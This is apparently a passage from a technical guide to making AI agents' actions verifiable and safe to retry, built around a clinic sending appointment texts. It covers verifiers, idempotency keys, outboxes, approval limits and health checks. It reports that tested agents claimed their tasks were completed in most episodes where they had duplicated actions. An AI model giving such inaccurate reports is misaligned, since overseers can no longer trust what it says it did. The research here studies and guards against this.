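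In the later version, code does most of the final check. The code looks for the answer's main figures in the tools' outputs and recalculates totals from the rows the agent retrieved. The model then checks only whether the answer addresses the right question. The model also supervises the agent during the run, once an error has appeared. If the final check rejects an answer, the agent can revise it once.

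| | No Monitor | Monitor | Monitor with only code in the final check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 45.6% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Fabricated answers | 17.3% | 10.8% | 13.4% |
| Fabricated answers after partial data | 38.3% | 32.1% | 40.7% |

The last row shows the main weakness. A shortened table doesn't produce an error, so the full Monitor never intervened in 224 of the 324 runs with this type of fault. Recalculating the total doesn't help, because the sum is correct for the rows the agent received. The code would need evidence from elsewhere, such as a separate count of the rows the table should have. A clinic could make the same mistake by checking the agent's report against the tool's reply, because the two would match even with rows missing.

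Advani also tested simpler code that learns from past runs which words tend to accompany false success. It scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen, compared with at most 0.65 for the models, and found four to eight times as many false successes for the same number of flagged runs. It needs many reliably labeled past failures, and it can only flag suspicious runs, so a person or another program still has to check the actual state.

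Fixed code is best for checking most of the clinic's postcondition. It can compare the date and hour in the diary, count the texts and read the delivery status. A second model could check things that are hard to program, such as whether the wording would make a patient think the Tuesday appointment still stands. The agent can start these checks and pass on the results, but it shouldn't be able to change "unknown" to "delivered".

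### Agents that see only a screen

Some agents have no direct access to a database or a provider's status reports. A computer-use agent, for example, works with ordinary software by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. It may finish a job on a page that displays "Message sent", which shows that the software accepted the message but doesn't confirm that it was delivered.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents the Universal Verifier, a program that judges a computer use agent's work from saved screenshots and actions. It first writes a list of criteria from the task alone, so that the agent's behaviour can't influence them. It then compares every screenshot with every criterion and examines the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. When a screenshot contradicts the agent's claims, the screenshot takes precedence.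 A separate pass checks for unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in a shopping basket.

The verifier gives separate verdicts on how well the agent worked and whether the user got the result. If a login page blocks an agent that has done everything correctly, the agent's work can get a full score while the outcome is still a failure. For the clinic's lost text, separate verdicts would likewise record the bad result for the patient even though the agent worked well.

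Rosset and colleagues compared three verifiers with human judgements on one set of 140 runs and another of 106:

| Verifier | Failures accepted as successes | Successes rejected as failures |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's, as published | 45% and 60% | 24% and 12% |
| WebJudge, as published | 22% and 40% | 33% and 12% |
| Universal Verifier | 1% and 8% | 32% and 31% |

Part of the difference came from the Universal Verifier's newer model, GPT-5.2. With the same model, the two older verifiers accepted between 7% and 28% of failures. The Universal Verifier also rejects nearly a third of real successes. Suppose a clinic's agent carries out 100 jobs and 80 succeed. At the error rates from the second set, the verifier would pass about 55 of the successes and 2 of the failures. A person would have to check the other 43 jobs, 25 of which had succeeded. That may be worthwhile for a cancelled operation,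 but it is a lot of extra work for routine reminders.

The human judgements weren't perfect either. After seeing the verifier's reasoning, people changed 16.6% of their verdicts on outcomes, nearly all from success to failure. They may have overlooked real failures the first time, or some may have deferred to the verifier.

A verifier that reads saved screenshots can't find evidence that the agent never displayed, so the agent has to visit the pages that show the outcome before it finishes. At the clinic, it could reload the diary, because a web page may show a change before the server has saved it. It could then open the provider's message log to check the text's current status.

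## Retrying without repeating the effect

Like the booking request, a request to send a text can time out and leave the outcome uncertain. The tool should retry if the request never reached the provider, but not if the provider sent the text and only its reply was lost.

*Callability Is Not Operability*, which introduces a set of tests called AFT-Bench, defines this problem formally. Let *h* and *h′* be two possible histories, Γ(*h*) what the agent can observe after *h*, and *A*(*h*) the set of next actions that would be safe after *h*. The agent faces "operational ambiguity" when

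Γ(*h*) = Γ(*h′*) and *A*(*h*) ∩ *A*(*h′*) = ∅

The two histories look the same but have no safe action in common. At the clinic, *A*(*h*) contains only "leave it" and *A*(*h′*) contains only "send it again". No model can choose correctly in both, though a stronger model may guess better which history is more likely.

The provider can make retrying safe in two ways. It can reveal whether the text has gone out, for example through a status lookup, so that the sender knows whether to send it again. Or it can recognise and ignore repeated requests, so that sending again is safe in either case.

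### The two generals problem

More confirmations can't remove all uncertainty, as a classic puzzle about unreliable networks shows. Two generals are camped on opposite sides of a town and will win only if they attack on the same day. They communicate by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first general proposes a day but won't attack without knowing that the message arrived. The second sends a confirmation but doesn't know whether it arrived.

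No number of further messages can guarantee that the two generals attack together. If any plan always worked, there would be one that used the fewest messages. The general who sends the last message in that plan can't know whether it arrived, so he must attack either way. The other general must then attack even if the last message never comes. The plan would therefore work without that message, which contradicts the assumption that it used the fewest.

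The clinic's problem is easier because the clinic and the provider don't have to act together. If the network recovers and the clinic keeps asking, it will eventually learn whether its request took effect. Until then, it needs an action that is safe in either case.

### Requests that are still on their way

Asking the provider can also give a misleading answer. Suppose the tool times out at 10:02, looks in the provider's message log at 10:03, finds nothing and sends the text again. If the first request was waiting in a queue, it may still go out at 10:04, giving the patient two texts.

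Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that checking alone can't rule out a duplicate text. If the first request was lost, an agent that finishes the job must resend at some point, say within ten minutes. Suppose the request is only delayed, by more than ten minutes plus the time a new text takes to show up in the log. Until the agent resends, it sees the same thing as if the request had been lost, so it resends here too and creates a duplicate. Waiting helps only if the provider guarantees a maximum delay.

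Li tested nine models on simulated services such as billing, email and software deployment, in 25,930 episodes. When only the reply was lost, the six strongest models almost always checked before retrying and duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes. When the first request was still on its way, they duplicated it in 56%. When the network delivered a successful request twice, 74% of episodes ended with a duplicate. The agent sees no error in that case, so it has no reason to check.

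Waiting worked well when the delay was short and known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking produced exactly the right number of effects in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour did so in only 84%, and the average episode took 50 minutes.

Letting agents check whether an action worked can even increase duplication. The duplicate rate was about 30% for actions whose results agents could look up, compared with 13% for those they couldn't. The strongest agents usually asked a person when they had no lookup, but when they had one, they trusted a result that came too early. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated something, so their final reports wouldn't have alerted anyone.

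### Idempotency keys

An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same result as doing it once. Setting an appointment to Monday at 15:00 is idempotent, but sending a text isn't. An idempotency key is an identifier that makes it harmless to repeat a request like the text. The clinic's tool might send its text request with the key "run-5531-text-1". The provider saves the key along with its reply. If the provider receives the same key again, it returns the saved reply and doesn't send another text. The saved reply also includes the message number the clinic missed the first time, which it needs to match the delivery receipt later.

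In Li's tests, offering agents a key for every action that a retry could duplicate cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4% with no other change. Agents used the keys in 98% of episodes without being told to. When agents resent a request with its original key while the first request was still on its way, none of the 432 retries produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or had invented a new key for the retry.

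A key protects a request only if the first attempt included it, the retry has the same content, and the provider still has the key on record. If the first attempt had no key, the provider can't connect it to a later request that has one. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) runs its tests on a simulated service where keys last 24 hours. With that limit, a text that the clinic first sent on Thursday and retried on Saturday could go out twice.

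The clinic's software should choose, store and attach the key itself, because some models can pick the wrong one. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, the valid key for a request that had timed out, together with an invalid one. When they labelled the invalid key "Alternative key string", Luna retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions. When they labelled it "Candidate recovery key", Luna did so in only 10 of 40. The test was small and artificial, and it found this weakness in only one model, as two other versions of GPT-5.6 chose correctly every time.

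What the key is made from also matters. Mansoor and colleagues calculate theirs from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time window. If the software crashes and recalculates the key in a later window, the retry gets a new key and is no longer protected against sending the text twice. If the clinic deliberately sends two texts with the same wording in one window, they would share a key and the provider would drop the second. A key built from the execution identifier and the text's sequence number avoids both problems.

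### What 100 lost replies cost

Suppose the clinic's provider receives and delivers 10,000 texts, and 1% of its replies get lost. The clinic then sees 100 timeouts for texts that have already arrived. If its software retries each one blindly, it sends about 100 duplicates. (One retry in 100 would lose its reply too, so software that keeps going would send about 101.)

Some retries are necessary because some requests never reach the provider. Suppose this happens to another 100 requests. The clinic then sees 200 identical timeouts, half of which need a retry. The table assumes that every retry gets through and that 10 of the texts the provider has sent are slow to appear in its log.

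| What the software does after a timeout | Missing texts | Duplicate texts |
|---|---|---|
| Never retries | 100 | 0 |
| Always retries, without a key | 0 | 100 |
| Checks the log and retries if the text isn't there | 0 | 10 |
| Always retries with the original key | 0 | 0 |

If the provider doesn't accept keys, the best policy depends on whether a repeated action or a missing one does more harm. A second copy of an appointment text is a small annoyance, but a missing one can make the patient miss the visit, so it is better for the clinic to retry. A second charge to the patient's card does more harm than a missing one, so in that case it is better to stop and ask someone.

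### Which failures to retry, and how often

AWS recommends classifying a failure before responding to it. Retrying every failure wastes time on requests that can never succeed and delays the person who could fix them. If a request isn't protected by a key, the software also has to consider whether the action might already have taken effect.

| Response | Did the action take effect? | What to do |
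|---|---|---|
| "Too many requests" (429) | Normally not | Wait as long as the service asks, then retry |
| "Service unavailable" (503) | Usually not | Retry after increasing delays |
| "Invalid request" (400), such as a malformed phone number | No | Don't repeat it unchanged; correct it or ask someone |
| "Permission denied" (403) | No | Stop and report it |
| "Internal error" (500), or a timeout | Unknown | Retry with the same key, or check first |

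An internal error (500) deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because a service can complete an action and then fail while preparing its reply. In Li's tests, clear errors such as 429 and 503 led to duplicates in 0.4% of episodes. When the service returned a 500 after completing the action, the strongest models duplicated it in 8% of episodes and two weaker models in 47%.

For temporary failures, AWS recommends exponential backoff with jitter. With exponential backoff, the maximum wait doubles after each attempt, for example from 1 second to 2, 4 and 8, up to some limit. Jitter means the software waits a random time between zero and that maximum. Otherwise, customers whose requests failed together also retry together. If a brief outage affects 5,000 customers and all of them retry after exactly 8 seconds, the provider gets 5,000 requests at once and may fail again. If the retries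 are spread randomly over those 8 seconds, it gets about 625 a second.

Retries also need a limit, and somebody has to know which programs are retrying. If the agent tries three times, the tool tries three times per call, and the library that sends web requests tries three times for each of those, one text can produce 27 requests. Li found that automatic retries in the layer below the agent reduced the share of episodes with exactly the right effects from 72% to 50%. That layer had already created the duplicate by the time the model saw a result. It is safer to let one layer do all the retrying and turn retries off in the others.

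The clinic should also set a time limit, because a text about Monday's appointment is useless by Monday evening. When a request reaches either limit, the software can move it to a dead-letter queue, a separate list of messages it has stopped trying to send. Each entry should include the original request, its key, the approval and the error from every attempt. A dead-letter queue that nobody watches is no better than VA's unknown queue, so each entry has to reach a person.

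Engineers often empty such a queue by resending everything in it after they fix the fault. This is risky for approved actions because by then the provider may have deleted the keys, or the patient may have moved the appointment again. The software should check for both before it resends anything.

### The outbox pattern

These retries work only if the software has a record of what it has to send. If it changes the booking and crashes before requesting the text, it has nothing to retry. If it requests the text first, the patient may get a text about Monday and then the change to the booking may fail.

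The outbox pattern solves this by saving the duty to send the message in the same database transaction as the change to the data:

1. The software moves the appointment and adds a row to a table called the outbox. The row contains the text, the phone number, the execution identifier and the idempotency key. The database saves both changes or neither.
2. A separate program looks for unsent rows and sends each text to the provider with its key.
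3. When the provider accepts the text, the program saves the message number and marks the row as accepted.
4. If the program crashes between sending the text and marking the row, it finds the same row after restarting and sends the text again with the same key.

Step 4 shows why an outbox needs idempotency keys. The outbox ensures that the program sends the request at least once, and the key prevents a repeat from having any further effect. OpenClaw's redesign follows the same principle by recording the intention to send a message before contacting the chat app.

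The booking and the outbox have to be in the same database. If another company runs the booking system, the clinic can't add an outbox table to it. The clinic can instead save both tasks in its own database when the coordinator approves the action, and carry out each one with its own key. The two tasks then no longer share a transaction, so the software should request the text only after it has confirmed the booking. In either design, the outbox covers the text only until the provider accepts it, and a phone network can still lose it after that.

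### Verify before retry, line by line

Many services don't accept idempotency keys, so checking first is often the best protection available. Mansoor and colleagues combine the two methods in a wrapper, a layer of software around each tool. It needs the action, a key, a maximum number of retries *N*, and a verifier that tests the postcondition and returns true, false or unknown. The algorithm runs as follows:

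1. Carry out the action with the key.
2. Repeat steps 3 to 6 up to *N* times.
3. Read the response. If it reports success, return success.
4. If it reports a definite failure, return failure.
5. If it is ambiguous, wait, with a longer wait on each pass, and then run the verifier.
6. If the verifier returns true, return success. If it returns unknown, start the next pass. If it returns false, carry out the action again with the same key.
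7. After the last pass, return failure.

Step 3 accepts any response that reports success, and the verifier runs only after an ambiguous response, so a false "Appointment moved, patient notified" would go unchecked. Step 7 reports a still-unknown outcome as a failure, which could lead someone to repeat an action that worked. If the algorithm retries on its last pass, it also returns failure without checking the result of that retry. A clinic that uses this method should verify reported successes too, check once more after the last retry, and let the wrapper return "unknown".

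Mansoor and colleagues designed the method for four failure modes. The table applies the algorithm to each of them at the clinic.

| Failure mode | At the clinic | What the algorithm does |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout after dispatch | The provider sends the text, but its reply gets lost | Finds the text in the log and doesn't resend it |
| Delayed visibility | The text has gone out, but the log doesn't show it yet | Resends it, and only the key prevents a duplicate |
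| Partial success | The appointment moves, but the interpreter's booking doesn't | Misses it if the booking system reports success |
| Stale conflict | A receptionist gives the Monday slot to someone else first | Returns failure if the booking system reports the conflict |

A key may not help after a partial success either. Some services return their saved reply to the half-finished request, so a retry completes the job only if the service can resume where it stopped.

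Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper in 300 simulated runs with one small model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. In one task, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send one welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. Each combination of task, method and fault level had 25 runs. At the low fault level, 5% of calls timed out after dispatch; at the high level, 35% did, and the other faults were also more common. The comparison agent had instructions to retry without checking and to leave out keys.

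| Task and fault level | Success, blind retry | Success, wrapper | Duplicates, blind retry | Duplicates, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

The wrapper reduced duplicates in all six settings. The reduction was statistically significant in four of them, although the paper's summary of its results reports significance in all six. In the customer task with many faults, the wrapper had a 100% success rate even though a fifth of the runs contained duplicates. This is probably because the task's published postcondition checks whether the customer is active but doesn't count the messages.

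In a separate test on the customer task, checking without retrying gave about 80% success and 20% duplicates, compared with 72% and 28% for the full wrapper, which also retries. The gap is small and may be due to chance, but it supports the paper's conclusion that most of the benefit came from checking.

Stronger models gain less from a wrapper like this because they already check. Li reproduced the wrapper, and Claude Opus 5.5 had exactly the right effects in 77% of episodes with or without it. In a more elaborate version, the agent was told that the layer would verify before any retry. This did harm in one case, when requests were still on their way. GPT-6 Sol asked a person in 12% of episodes without the layer and 3% with it, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The layer's check couldn't detect those requests either, so telling the model about the check falsely reassured it.

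### Results from AFT-Bench

AFT-Bench measures how much the tool's interface matters by keeping the task, model and planted fault the same and changing only the information or guarantees the interface gives the agent. The pooled results cover Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol.

In one comparison, the service completed an action but its reply was lost. An interface that identified each effect and guaranteed safe repeats reduced duplicates by 56.9 percentage points compared with an ordinary interface (72 pairs of runs, 95% interval 37.5 to 76.4). In a second comparison, a record or permission changed between planning and execution, and the right result was often to do nothing. Stronger conditions on the action reduced unsafe commits, meaning changes that should no longer have gone through, by 50.0 points (interval 30.6 to 68.1).

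Checking the postcondition reduced incorrect final claims by an average of 28 points. The reduction was 47.9 points for DeepSeek, 35.4 for Qwen and zero for GPT, which already reported uncertain results cautiously. Safe repeats also helped GPT less, though the pooled figure doesn't depend on checking alone. When the effect tests were repeated on a real database, the weaker interfaces produced nine duplicates and three unsafe commits, while the stronger ones produced none.

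These figures apply only when the fault occurs. If one reply in 100 gets lost, a 56.9-point reduction prevents about 57 duplicates per 10,000 actions.

### What the Model Context Protocol supplies

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard whose software libraries passed 400 million downloads a month in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Its 28 July 2026 revision makes long-running actions easier to follow. Under the revision's Tasks extension, a server can answer a call with a task identifier, which the agent's software can use to check the status later. The MCP documentation instructs servers to save the task durably before replying, so the task still exists if the connection then breaks.

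This doesn't help if the reply containing the identifier gets lost. The revision also removed the method for listing tasks, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), so the protocol itself offers no way to find the task. Cancelling a task doesn't guarantee that a retry is safe, because a server may acknowledge the cancellation and still finish the work.

Under the new rules, a broken response stream loses the request. The agent's software must send it again with a new request identifier, so the server can't use that identifier to recognise a repeat. *the protocol learned to stop and ask*, a newsletter from the software company TinyFish, quotes guidance from the US National Security Agency that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP". It also points out that the new way to pause for a person's input works by repeating the original call. If a tool sends a text message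 before it pauses, it may send another when it resumes.

Applications therefore have to supply their own keys, usually as an ordinary input to the tool. They also have to decide when to allow a retry and what evidence shows that the action worked. An MCP server can label a tool as idempotent, but the label is only a hint. Li argues that the protocol should define a standard key, a way to look up the status of every action that changes something, and a place to state the maximum delay. The results with keys are good evidence for adding at least the standard key.

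### When a retry is still the approved action

The coordinator approved one text, so a retry that could send a second one may go beyond her approval. Single-use approvals don't prevent this by themselves. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who confirms a $500 transfer. The system issues a token that permits one transfer, and the transfer succeeds, but the reply gets lost. The agent asks again and gets a new token, so the user pays twice after confirming once, even though each token was used only once.

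Xu and colleagues therefore attach the limit to the approval instead of the token. They define an authorisation as (σ, *e*, *b*), where σ is the exact action, *e* is the person's confirmation and *b* is the number of times the action may take effect. A permanent record marks each permitted use as issued, prepared or committed. The software marks the use as prepared and fixes its idempotency key before contacting the service. If no reply comes, it continues the same use with the same key, whereas EffectMatch requires a new approval after a crash. The record limits how many uses can start, but a retry can still repeat the effect if the service ignores the key.

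A retry at the clinic must pass three tests to stay within the original approval. First, the request must be unchanged. One way to ensure this, which *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes, is to save the complete call when the agent asks for approval and later run that copy. If the provider rejects the phone number and the agent finds another in the patient's file, sending to the new number is a different action, and so is sending an email instead. The coordinator may be happy with either, but she hasn't approved them yet.

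The approval must also still be valid. If it has expired, or the patient has since cancelled, the software should stop even though the request is the same.

Finally, the retry must not be able to add an effect that nobody approved. Liu and colleagues consider a retry justified only if the same key still protects the request, or if the evidence proves that the first attempt has ended, had no effect and can't have one later. An empty message log proves none of these three things. A retry that meets neither condition may still turn out well, but nothing guarantees it.

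When neither condition holds, the software can prompt the coordinator again, as long as the screen shows that the first text may have gone out. If it shows the original request as though it were new, she may approve a duplicate without knowing it. The clinic can also ask her in advance to approve "one text, and one repeat if the provider doesn't reply". A duplicate would then be part of what she approved, and the tool could retry without interrupting her.

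## Health checks on the services an action depends on

Retries can't deliver a text while the message provider is broken. If the clinic learns about the fault beforehand, it can hold the text back or have a receptionist phone the patient. A health check can give that warning, because it tests whether a service can do its job now, independently of any one action. (Reconciliation comes later and follows each approved action to its own result.)

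### Four levels of check

The clinic can check its texting at four levels, each covering more of the route from its software to a patient's phone.

| Level | At the clinic | What a pass proves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The process answers | The sending program replies to a web request | The program is running | An expired password, a stuck queue |
| Its dependencies answer | The program can reach its database and log in to the provider | The listed parts are available | A part nobody listed; a provider that accepts texts and loses them |
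| A test message completes the route | A test text arrives on a phone at the clinic | One text got through, on that route, at that time | Occasional losses; faults on other routes |
| Real traffic shows normal delivery | The usual share of patients' texts has delivery receipts | Most patients' texts are arriving | Faults that affect few patients; faults at quiet times |

A first-level check uses so few computing resources that a monitor can run it every few seconds, and it quickly detects a program that has crashed. But it gives almost no information about whether the program is doing its work correctly. For example, VA's record system was up and accepting orders while it sent thousands of them to the unknown queue.

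At the second level, somebody has to list what the service needs. The mail server in Four Robots' *Health Checks* looks up the mail servers for gmail.com, connects to its own database and checks when its security certificate expires. The certificate check is especially useful because it can warn staff before anything breaks. FluentSMTP's *Connection Health Check*, from the manual for a tool that sends email from WordPress websites, describes a daily test of the mail connection. A password that stops working just after the test could go unnoticed for almost 24 hours. Like Telebugs, the tool avoids email for these alerts, using chat services such as Slack and Telegram instead.

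Test messages cover the parts that the clinic can't inspect. DeliverScope, another WordPress tool, offers automatic test emails every 5 to 60 minutes. These tests need confirmation from the receiving end, for example from a program that reads the test mailbox. SentWatch also monitors email from WordPress sites, and its developers had to correct some tests that couldn't detect failures because they assumed sending had succeeded.

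Only the fourth level measures what happens to patients' own texts. Its results are delayed because receipts take time to arrive. It also depends on recent texts, so if the clinic sends nothing overnight, the 8am figures don't show whether the first text of the day will get through.

Running several levels together also helps locate a fault. If the test text fails while the dependency checks pass, the problem is probably with the provider or a phone network.

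### A missing mail login at dealwork.ai

*The Silent Message Problem*, an undated post by the company dealwork.ai, describes a failure that a second-level check could have caught. Dealwork.ai runs an online marketplace where people and AI agents bid for work. One agent, Nimbus, sent a direct message to a customer who had money in their account. The marketplace saved the message and returned 201, the web code for "created". It should then have emailed the customer about it, but the software had no login details for a mail server.

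The function that sends these emails returned "false" without raising an error. Nobody could tell from the log whether the mail server was missing or the message had no recipients, and the company's automated tests all passed. The only sign of trouble was that nobody replied. The marketplace limits an agent to three messages per cycle to prevent spam, so agents were using up their allowance on messages that the recipients didn't know about.

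The company added a field called `notifications.smtp_configured` to its health check. If the login details are missing, the response now includes a warning that notification emails are "silently dropped". The change took little work and would catch the same mistake if it happened again. But the field shows only whether the details exist, so it would still be true with a wrong password, a suspended mail account or a spam filter that blocks every email. Somebody also has to read the warning or set up a program to read it. This is one company's report of its own fault, and it doesn't include how many emails the company lost or for how long.

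### How many test messages are enough

If a fault stops every message, the first test finds it. Partial faults are much harder to find. Suppose a fault loses 5% of texts at random, so each test has a 95% chance of passing. The chance that 20 tests in a row all pass is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

More than a third of the time, then, the clinic would see 20 successful tests and conclude that nothing was wrong. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, it needs enough tests, *n*, that

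0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The smallest *n* that works is 59. Running 59 tests takes almost five hours at one every five minutes, or about two and a half days at one an hour. Detecting a fault that loses 0.5% of texts would take 598 tests. As a rule of thumb, the number of tests needed is about 3 divided by the share of texts lost.

This calculation assumes that every text has the same chance of getting lost. If the clinic's test phone is on one network and the fault is in another, every test will pass, however many the clinic sends, while every text to patients on the faulty network disappears. The clinic therefore needs a test phone on each major network. Email has the same problem, because the clinic can't tell from a test mailbox with one email company that another company has started to treat its messages as spam.

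Totals can hide a fault on one route even when the clinic monitors real traffic. Suppose a small network carries five of the clinic's 100 daily texts and loses all of them. The share with a receipt after four hours falls from 97% to about 92%, which staff could mistake for normal variation. A separate figure for that network would show that none of the five texts were delivered.

### Heartbeats

Some programs have no address a monitor can query, and a program that has crashed can't report its own crash. A heartbeat check handles both cases. The program sends a signal at regular intervals while it is working, and a separate monitor raises an alarm if the signal stops.

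The clinic's reconciliation program runs every 15 minutes and could send a heartbeat after each run. The monitor could raise an alarm after 35 minutes without one, which allows for one missed run. The monitor should run on a different computer, preferably one hosted by a different company, so that one power cut doesn't stop both.

The heartbeat should also come from the code that does the real work, because a separate timer can keep sending heartbeats while that work is stuck. The reconciliation program should send its heartbeat only after it has gone through the whole list of overdue items. The program that sends texts should ideally send its heartbeat after a test text has arrived, so that the check also tests the delivery route.

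### Gray failure

*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) draws on incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to explain why large computer systems can fail without setting off an alarm. It defines gray failure as a state in which a system is unhealthy for at least one of its users, which can be people or other programs, while the system's own monitor reports that it is healthy. One of its examples is a program that is stuck but still has a working heartbeat.

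| | Users find it working | A user finds it broken |
|---|---|---|
| **The monitor shows it as healthy** | No visible failure | Gray failure |
| **The monitor shows a fault** | Early warning, or a false alarm | Ordinary failure, and repair can start |

In one kind of incident, virtual machines (computers simulated in software) had severe trouble connecting to the network. The monitor kept receiving their heartbeats because these travelled through the physical computer running the machines rather than the faulty connection. No repair started until a customer complained. The clinic could miss a failure in the same way if it checks its provider only over the web, since the texts travel over phone networks.

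Spare equipment doesn't always protect users from gray failure, and it can make matters worse. When a network switch stops completely, other switches take over its traffic. When a switch loses only some of the data, the network keeps using it. Suppose a request sends *m* messages, each through one of *n* switches chosen at random. The chance that at least one message goes through the faulty switch is

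1 − ((*n* − 1) / *n*)ᵐ

If each request sends ten messages, and each message is routed at random through one of four switches, there is about a 94% chance that at least one message passes through a given faulty switch. One faulty switch could therefore slow down nearly every request. Adding more switches adds more places for such a fault to occur.

Huang and colleagues also describe how these failures develop. At first, a small fault stays hidden because the system compensates for it. Users then begin to notice problems that the monitor doesn't detect. Eventually the whole system may fail, and the monitor then detects the failure too. A typical example is a program that gradually uses up its computer's memory.

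"Gray Failure: The Achilles' Heel of Cloud-Scale Systems" reports from experience that most cloud incidents involve gray failure, in which a fault affects users but the monitor misses it. The paper's main remedy is to bring the monitor's view closer to the users' view. A monitor can track several signs of health at once, send test traffic that resembles real use, and combine observations from many places. The paper acknowledges that some difference will remain, because no monitor can measure everything that every user does.

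### Emergency calls on the Optus network

On 18 September 2025, work for a firewall upgrade at Optus, an Australian phone company, stopped hundreds of people from reaching Triple Zero, the country's emergency number. AI was not involved. According to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*, Optus said police had linked two deaths to the failure.

Unlike the clinic's appointment, the change was not properly approved. TelSoc's *CommsDay Story of the Week* reproduces a trade newspaper's account of Kerry Schott's independent review, which Optus had commissioned. According to that account, an Optus engineer approved a flawed plan to isolate the equipment, which none of the six earlier upgrades had required. The instructions to Nokia, the contractor, didn't clearly include diverting traffic first. Three peer reviews missed the error, and the change skipped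 a deeper engineering review because Nokia had rated it "no impact". The case is still relevant here because of what happened to the monitoring afterwards.

When Nokia locked the equipment, ordinary calls failed briefly and then connected another way. Emergency calls had to register again each time, and 455 of 605 attempts failed. According to Optus's timeline in Information Age's *Behind the scenes of the Optus Triple Zero outage*, the first call failed at 12:18am and the last at 2:31pm, more than 14 hours later.

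Optus monitored emergency calls with nationwide totals, which hid failures in individual states. An alert did appear within minutes, but Nokia dismissed it as part of the planned firewall work. Another followed about half an hour later. Optus opened an incident and asked whether the firewall work was the cause, but nobody investigated. Checks after the change also showed call failures rising, but staff missed the increase.

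Five customers then phoned Optus to report that they couldn't reach Triple Zero. The operators were following a script about immediate danger and didn't pass any of the reports on. Optus tested emergency calls only after South Australia's ambulance service contacted it, about 13 hours after the first failure.

This was a gray failure, since the national figures looked healthy while callers couldn't get help. But better monitoring alone might not have been enough, because staff had already dismissed the alerts they did receive.

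Telstra, the company that answers Triple Zero calls, didn't notice the failure either. Phones that can't use their own network are supposed to try another one, and 66 callers got through that way. Telstra explained in iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* that these extra calls, over 14 hours in two states and the Northern Territory, didn't stand out. That is fewer than five an hour. The drop in volume from the lost calls was also within normal daily variation.

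When Optus wanted to check on the people whose calls had failed, Nokia's data showed no unsuccessful calls, because those calls had never reached the part of the network that normally supplies call records. A failure rate calculated from those records would have been zero.

Emergency test calls from the affected area would probably have exposed the fault quickly. If each test had connected only as often as the real calls did, the chance of four tests all connecting would have been about 0.4%. An ordinary test call would probably have connected and so missed the fault. According to The Edge Singapore, the review found that Optus lacked automated safeguards that should have detected the failure within minutes. iTnews' *Singtel open to selling "meaningful minority stake" in Optus* reports that Optus has since introduced more automated call testing and a team that monitors emergency calls. Customer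 service staff can now contact that team directly.

The Australian government has found a similar gap in its own rules. Triple Zero Custodian's *Triple Zero Legislative and Regulatory Review* (2026) explains that regular performance reports cover the organisation that answers emergency calls, although each call may first pass through several networks. In May 2026, those networks still had no specific performance standards.

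### Checking before the agent acts

An agent can use health checks before it asks for approval and again just before the tool runs. The first check lets the approval screen include a warning such as "texts to one network have been failing since 9:40". The second can catch a provider failure that began while the request was waiting for the coordinator. At the clinic, this second check should come before the booking changes. Otherwise the agent could move the appointment and only then discover that it has no way to tell the patient.

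The result should include the time of the check and the routes it covered. The agent can then choose as follows:

| What the checks show | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Recent tests and real deliveries look normal | Proceed, but still wait for this text's own receipt |
| The provider is failing and the appointment is a week away | Wait and check again, up to a deadline |
| The provider is failing and the appointment is tomorrow | Use another channel, such as a phone call from reception |
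| Many recent texts have gone missing | Stop sending on that route for a while and tell a person |
| The last check is too old, or didn't run | Treat the service's health as unknown and tell the coordinator |

Switching channels needs approval, so the agent can save time by including the alternative in its original proposal: "Send a text, or ask reception to phone if texts aren't arriving."

A circuit breaker can automate the decision to stop sending. It is software that blocks requests to a failing service for a while, much as an electrical circuit breaker cuts off the current. For the clinic's texts, it could work like this:

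1. While the breaker is closed, texts go out normally and the breaker counts recent failures.
2. If 10 of the last 20 texts have failed, the breaker opens. New texts stay in the outbox.
3. After ten minutes, the breaker lets one test text through.
4. If the test text arrives, the breaker closes and the waiting texts go out gradually, once the software has checked that each is still needed. If it doesn't arrive, the breaker stays open for another ten minutes.

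A breaker that counts only errors and timeouts as failures would have stayed closed when the clinic's text got lost, because the provider had returned a success. The clinic should also count texts that have no delivery receipt after an hour. It needs a separate count for each phone network, so that a fault in one doesn't stop texts to the others. For a network that never returns receipts, it would have to use test texts instead, or the breaker would open and block texts to every patient on that network.

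### False alarms and overload

A limit stricter than 10 missing receipts out of 20 could often block a healthy service. Suppose 15% of texts normally have no receipt after an hour. If the breaker opened at 5 missing receipts out of 20, a normal batch of 20 would trigger it about 17% of the time. At 10 out of 20, this would happen about once in 4,000 batches. A false alarm at the clinic delays texts that would have arrived, or makes a receptionist phone patients who already know about their appointments.

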